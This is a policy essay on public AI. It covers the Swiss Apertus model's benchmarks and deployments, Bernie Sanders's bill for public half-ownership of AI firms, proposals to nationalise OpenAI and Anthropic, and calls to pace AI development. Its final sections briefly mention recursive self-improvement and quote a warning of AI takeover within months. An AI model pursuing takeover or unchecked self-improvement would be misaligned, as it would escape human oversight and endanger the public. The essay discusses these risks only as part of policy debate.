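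Apertus cost no more than the $100 million that Schneier and Sanders had given in 2023 as the minimum for a leading model's training run, but by 2025 that amount no longer bought a competitive model. Companies do not usually publish what a run costs. Schneier and Sanders describe frontier models as having many trillions of parameters and probably several times as much training data as Apertus. The computing a run needs grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a model with 2 trillion parameters and three times the data would need about 86 times as much computing as Apertus. That would cost roughly $3 billion at the lower rate. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which could cut the cost to a tenth of that or less. A budget the size of NIST's would have paid for sixteen runs at the 2023 price. This very rough calculation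 suggests that it might now pay for about five runs of a model that uses a fraction of its parameters for each word, or half a run of one that uses them all.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download. The table gives some of their results, as percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and Global-MMLU is its multilingual version. In HellaSwag, a model picks the sentence that plausibly comes next in an everyday description, and MATH consists of competition problems.

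| Model | Developer | MMLU | Global-MMLU | HellaSwag | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 69.6 | 62.7 | 78.1 | 30.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute (non-profit) | 77.9 | 61.3 | 86.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 86.6 | 77.7 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss public institutions | 60.9 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 18.2 |
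| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 52.4 | 43.1 | 71.4 | 5.2 |

Apertus does fairly well for a fully open model, particularly in languages other than English. But the Meta and Alibaba models, both from 2024, were already far ahead of it in academic knowledge and mathematics, and GPT-5 scores above 92% on MMLU. Apertus trailed even on its team's own questions about Switzerland, where it was built. Before any fine-tuning, the larger Apertus answered 60.2% of them correctly, compared with 72.7% for Alibaba's model.

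The Allen Institute's OLMo, which no government controls, is as open as Apertus and beats it on most of these tests with fewer than half the parameters. If the aim is transparency, a non-profit can supply it, which also complicates the case for a public option. Schneier and Sanders answer that a non-profit depends on its backers, and the Allen Institute gets its computing from Google and Nvidia.

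Schneier and Sanders argue that benchmark scores exaggerate the difference. They cite an analysis which found that when one model scored 20% higher than another on tests like MMLU, people preferred it only 67% of the time. They infer that a user might prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about one time in three. That inference is weak because the figure describes models in general and nobody had compared these two.

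A later and more useful test comes from Liip, a Zurich digital agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city. One version of the chatbot uses Apertus and another uses an OpenAI model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) compares the version of Apertus released in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in its family. Given the same twenty questions, Luna answered six better, Apertus answered two better, and they tied on twelve. In ordinary use, Liip's automatic scoring rated 87% of Luna's answers as good and 59% of Apertus's.

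The comparison is not quite fair to Apertus, because its chatbot used weaker search software and received only half as much source text with each question. When someone asked for the mayor's name, Apertus replied that it could not find it, probably because of the search software. But Liip had cut the source text to save money. Apertus cost roughly four times as much per token as Luna, so in this case the public model did not set a baseline for price either.

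### Who uses it

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads, at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred adapted versions. Downloads are a poor measure of use, as Swissinfo points out, but some of the deployments are substantial. The canton of Ticino has decided to move the automatic translation of its administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most because it handles confidential personal papers in many languages. CSCS (2026) adds that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

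The general public can try Apertus through a non-profit service called Public AI. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) lists version 1.5's new features, including image reading and an optional mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The service is free for now because several partners, including Amazon's cloud business, have donated computing. Public AI has said it will explore other ways to fund the service, including advertising, the business model that Schneier blames for making Google untrustworthy.

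Singapore shows how hard it is for a public project to stay independent of corporate models. AI Singapore, a government programme, trained the first versions of SEA-LION from scratch, on a small scale, to serve the languages of Southeast Asia. Most recent versions are adaptations of models from Google and Alibaba, which do not disclose their training data. *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* demands models that big technology companies neither license nor control, a standard those versions hardly meet. AI Singapore has since built one version on Apertus, because its researchers wanted to know exactly what data the underlying model was trained on. A small country can thus have a public model without paying for a full training run if it adapts one that another country has funded.

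Spain did more of the work domestically. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the ALIA models to specialise in the country's co-official languages. The models met with criticism in January 2025, and an improved version followed that December. Salamandra, a small model from the same centre, scores well below the small Apertus model in the table above.

### Can a weaker model set a baseline?

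The main difficulty for public AI is keeping up with private models, and its supporters saw this early. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) warned that a public model has to be "at least competitive with private options, or risk irrelevance". The public option is supposed to discipline companies by giving their customers an alternative. If the alternative is much worse, few customers will leave and the companies can ignore it. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino firm that builds products on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model was already about two years behind the best American ones when it came out. Version 2.0 is due in 2027, and the companies will keep improving their own models in the meantime.

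Schneier and Sanders conceded in 2023 that public AI might be lower in quality and slower to improve, but thought broader access would be worth it. They also doubted that public models had to be worse, given how often open-source programmers have out-innovated companies. Schneier has since said, in Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?*, that costs are falling and that models will become "largely interchangeable".

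The reply about access is a good reason to build a public model, but it doesn't show that the competitive mechanism works. A public library is worth having even if it never changes the price of a book. The mechanism would work if the forecast came true, as it may already have for some tasks. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translation, especially of sensitive documents. For AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, it finds Apertus weaker than even the other open-weight models. So a public model can probably compete where the task is fairly simple and the customer cares about confidentiality, which describes a good deal of government work, but it has much less to offer for agents, where companies are now improving fastest.

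The proposal has shifted in this direction. In the 2024 version, companies were supposed to match the public model's price, quality and ethics. In the book, Schneier and Sanders describe a baseline for "transparency, availability, and responsiveness", which no longer includes quality. They also say that democratic governments should not rely on secret, proprietary systems for civic decisions. A government that followed this advice would be a large customer for public models even if they were somewhat worse, and companies that wanted its business would have to open up their systems. Government purchasing seems a more promising way to put pressure on companies than consumer choice, although it depends on officials accepting the weaker product. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026, because it thought the model wasn't ready.

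Apertus's builders do not claim that it disciplines private companies. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said when version 1.5 came out that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". There is no clear case so far of a company lowering a price, disclosing its data or changing a policy because of a public model. Swissinfo's review of Apertus's first year and Schneier and Sanders's study of the model mention none. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton has agreed to share feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer, but this is a company helping a public model to improve.

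Commercial AI developers, though notorious for training on pirated books, have moved ahead of public developers on one ethical question by paying to license some of their training material. Apertus lets authors and publishers keep their work out of its training data but doesn't pay those whose work it uses. Schneier and Sanders put the licensing market at a billion dollars and worry that public developers who stay out of it will fall further behind in the quality of their data.

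## Rival remedies: state shareholding, nationalisation, the market and a slowdown

No public model has yet put much pressure on the big AI companies, so some politicians and writers want the government to take control of those companies. Free-market critics think government control would be worse than the problem. Many people in the industry want AI development to slow down, whoever owns it.

### Half the shares

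Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced his plan in June 2026 in a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He wants the government to use votes and board seats to block decisions that would hurt people. He also wants the public to share in the wealth, because developers trained their models on the writing, music and code of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, an interviewer asked how far a payment of $1,000 a year would go, and he answered that the board seats were more important.

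The bill followed on 18 June. Any AI company that sells more than $200 million a year would owe a one-time tax, payable in newly issued stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue another 100 and hand them to the Treasury. Its existing owners would keep their shares but own only half of the company. A firm with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business first.

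A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Under the bill text published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the commission's representatives on company boards would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even at the expense of profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

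The plan is weaker on how it would fund its payouts. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office values the shares at $7 trillion and proposes paying out 5% a year, about $350 billion. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Nvidia and some other suppliers are, but a yearly dividend of 5% of market value is high even for a profitable company.

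Sanders and Schneier answered the op-ed on 8 June, before the bill text appeared. They share both of the senator's aims but think that a state that owns shares comes to adopt the other shareholders' interests. If Nvidia doubled in value from $5 trillion, the public's stake would double too, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would have reasons to remove regulations and suppress competition. Their main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They write that the fund does not seem to have made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. They also say that American public pension funds rarely steer companies towards the public interest, because the funds have a legal duty to earn returns.

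The bill answers the pension-fund comparison by freeing the public's representatives from that duty, but it does not address dependence. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same objection from the other side of politics. It argues that a president who had promised voters an annual dividend would press the companies to deliver it, and would press harder as an election approached.

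Sanders and Schneier would pursue the two aims separately. To share the wealth, they suggest taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise tax on the energy that data centres use, or a tax on AI tokens. To influence the technology, they propose the public option, alongside regulation. Taxes don't avoid the problem entirely, because a treasury that taxes data centres also earns more when companies build more of them. Norway's government would presumably have grown dependent on oil money even if all of it had come from taxes. A tax is still safer than a shareholding, since the state would not lose money every time a new rule lowered a share price. But neither a tax nor a public model would let anyone stop a company from doing something harmful, which is what Bernie Sanders wanted most, so that would be left to regulation.

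Sanders and Schneier also ask why AI billionaires are open to such a plan, and suspect that the billionaires expect favourable policies in return. This criticism seems to fit Donald Trump's version better than Senator Bernie Sanders's. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, describes preliminary talks about companies voluntarily handing over some shares. Trump said that if Americans benefited from AI in this way, "they're going to like it better". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025, but Bernie Sanders told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about a plan that included half the board seats.

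### If the markets reject them

In August, Schneier and Sanders made the more radical proposal that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail in the financial markets, and split each in two. The part that develops models and products would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, which already manages a research portfolio of $200 billion. The part that runs the data centres would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or leave.

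They thought failure was quite likely. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

This is hard to reconcile with some of their earlier statements. In June they wrote that the idea was not to seize corporate AI as a public asset, and in Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026) Schneier had said that public AI would be a counterbalance to corporate AI and would not replace it. But the June objection was to a state that profits from a rising share price, and an agency without shares has no share price to protect. Google and Meta would also still exist, so the nationalised laboratories would have private competitors. The August plan would give the public option a model good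 enough to compete, which it has lacked so far.

It is less clear why a government should buy OpenAI if the company fails because free models are nearly as good. The government could adapt one of those models for far less money, as Singapore has done. Schneier and Sanders reply that the companies' scientists and products are valuable even if their shares are not. Another reason, which they do not give, is that someone else would buy a bankrupt OpenAI's assets, most likely the big cloud companies, whose power Schneier and Sanders already consider excessive.

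The markets have not rejected Anthropic. It went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. That valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). The share price reflects expected profits and could still fall, but the condition for nationalising Anthropic looks further off than it did in August.

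OpenAI is a better candidate. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. At that rate the company would lose about $44 billion in a year, more than a fifth of the research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders mention. Lower pay and fewer training runs would reduce the loss, but Schneier and Sanders do not estimate by how much.

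They were right about the open-weight models, the best of which are still some months behind the leaders. But the supply of these models may be less secure than they assumed. Alibaba launched its latest flagship model in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). New US rules also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

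Their premise that has aged worst is that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, is a "fanciful" goal. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption that much of theoretical computer science relied on, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites the evaluator METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve roughly twice as fast as they used to, largely because AI does more of the development. But Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its own staff on any task it set. General intelligence has not arrived, but anyone planning for the AI industry can no longer treat it as science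 fiction. If it did arrive, the companies might become enormously profitable, and investors would have no reason to reject them.

### Critics who want less state and critics who want more

Adam Thierer makes the market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas, products or business models will work, and that companies find out by competing. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer applies this argument to partial stakes as well as full ownership. He prefers to address AI's risks through broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, which puts him surprisingly close to Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Bernie Sanders's bill.

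American Action Forum adds that US law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies, because that person could coordinate them. Under the bill, representatives with a common set of goals would sit on every large AI company's board. The bill prohibits coordination, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

R Street also warns about bailouts. The bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing company, but government-sponsored enterprises had to state on their debt that the United States did not guarantee it, and the government has repeatedly rescued them anyway. Lenders who expect a rescue check less carefully how a company is run. This objection applies more strongly to the August essay than to the bill, because the essay says in advance that the state should step in when the companies fail. The essay would not compensate investors, which weakens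 the objection, but it does not mention lenders.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, is more worried about speech. According to Ma, he told his followers on X that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. A government that ran the AI people rely on could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks fears it would do this to conservatives, but anyone out of power has the same reason to worry. Yet private ownership has not kept companies and government apart. American Action Forum counts more than a dozen companies in which the Trump administration has taken direct stakes.

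On the left, Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argues for going beyond the senator's 50%. It contends that if technology executives are right that their products will destroy a massive share of jobs, they can hardly call it unfair when the public takes over part of their companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, who he says are embedding it in the security state. He proposes seizing the companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. He wrote the piece partly because readers had mistaken an earlier column for a call for a bailout. One of them had pointed out that France paid industry huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

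The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so Ackerman's plan would face an immediate legal challenge. After Anthropic's flotation, fair compensation for that company alone would exceed a trillion dollars. Waiting for a crash, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would make nationalisation much cheaper, but Ackerman thinks the danger is too urgent to wait.

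Not all socialists agree with him. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of class war designed to cheapen labour, and argues that changing its owner would not alter that. This contradicts Schneier and Sanders's view that market incentives determine whether an AI assistant frees a doctor's time or puts four other doctors out of work. Their example is persuasive for a single well-managed medical practice, but a public hospital on a tight budget could fire the four doctors too, so public ownership would have to come with different goals.

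### When the government is the danger

Ackerman distrusts the security state but would give control of the most powerful AI companies to it, or at least to the president who directs it. Schneier and Sanders face a milder version of the same problem. Commenting on the August essay, one reader of Schneier's blog predicted that the current administration would use nationalised AI for authoritarian control. Another replied that the plan made more sense for countries that run their public enterprises well.

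In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders write that automation gives the people at the top of any power structure more control, in democracies as well as in China. In their book they concede that a state could build public AI for the "oppression of its own citizens" and that public bodies can become corrupt. They reply in *How to build AI for democracy* that citizens can vote a government out, while a company's users have no such power over its owners, especially in a market with little competition.

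That is a fair answer to the charge that governments are no better than companies, but a weaker one to Sacks. Elections come years apart, and in the meantime a government could use AI to watch its opponents or shape what voters read. Voters also judge a government on its whole record, so a majority may well forgive the abuse of a minority. A customer who distrusts one chatbot can usually switch to another, but nobody can switch away from the state's police or benefits office.

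The design of the system may therefore protect people better than elections do. Schneier and Sanders want public models to exist beside private ones, and they say that states and cities could build them, as could national governments. If a president corrupted one public model, people would still have others. Nationalisation offers less of this protection, although local ownership of the data centres would help. The independence of Bernie Sanders's commission also looks fragile. His bill would let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Kornbluh notes that, after a Supreme Court ruling, a president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies without giving a reason.

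### Steering or slowing

The proposals so far are about who should own or tax AI, and would do little by themselves if it became too dangerous for anyone to own. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more specific measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies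 they were supposed to restrain.

Some members of Congress would go further. According to Kornbluh, Representative Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders propose a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Under another bill, government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. Kornbluh wants developers to prove that a model is safe, as drug companies must for a new medicine. She also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over within six to twelve months.

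Schneier and Sanders rejected most of this in August. They wrote that research pauses, moratoria on data centres and federal screening of frontier models treat AI as a purely technical danger and ignore the economic system that shapes it. They also thought China's success with open-weight models made a pledge to hold back deployment futile. Their goal was "not to slow its pace of improvement or scale of deployment" but to steer it towards public benefit.

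The point about China is a serious objection to a slowdown by one country, but less so to the letter, which asks for an international effort. The other objection is weaker. Screening models for the ability to design weapons would not make wages fairer, but its supporters don't claim it would, and Congress could both require screening and address wages. Public ownership would not remove the danger either, since a national laboratory could lose control of a model just as a company could. Schneier and Sanders wrote in the book that AI systems have no agency beyond what people choose to give them. Even if that is true, developers are choosing to give them a great deal, including a growing role in building their successors.

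Their own nationalisation plan would probably slow AI down. It would end the "perpetually dueling training runs" of competing companies and limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public, with Congress overseeing the laboratories. This resembles the federal control they had criticised the day before, going by the dates on Schneier's blog. But they accept limits on training when a public body imposes them on its own laboratory for reasons of cost and public benefit, and resist them as a safety rule for private companies.

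### The November platform

On 25 November Schneier and Sanders addressed the Democrats, who had just won control of Congress. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026) they cite an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. They mention Bernie Sanders's share plan among existing proposals but do not repeat their objection to it. Their own plan has three planks: limit the power of the largest technology companies, develop AI that benefits the whole public, and let people decide where to use it.

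They begin the first plank with data centres. Developers would have to match the power they use with new clean energy and install storage to relieve the grid. States that receive federal energy and economic grants would have to make their cities sign binding agreements with developers that set a minimum annual payment for each megawatt-hour consumed. This is meant to let a town bargain with a company that may be far richer than it is. They also want Democrats to refuse AI billionaires' campaign money and to bar members of Congress from trading stocks. The trading ban follows the same reasoning as their June essay, since a legislator who owns shares in a company has a reason to protect their price.

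Public AI fits most naturally under the second plank. Schneier and Sanders list fair and universal access to AI among the problems politicians have neglected, and since 2023 they have proposed a reasonably priced government model as the answer. Putting the companies first makes sense, because a town can charge a data centre for its electricity next year, while a public model to rival the private ones would take much longer to build. Trump could veto either plank until January 2029, which may be why they present the platform as a programme for the 2028 presidential campaign and urge Democrats to coordinate action in the states in the meantime.
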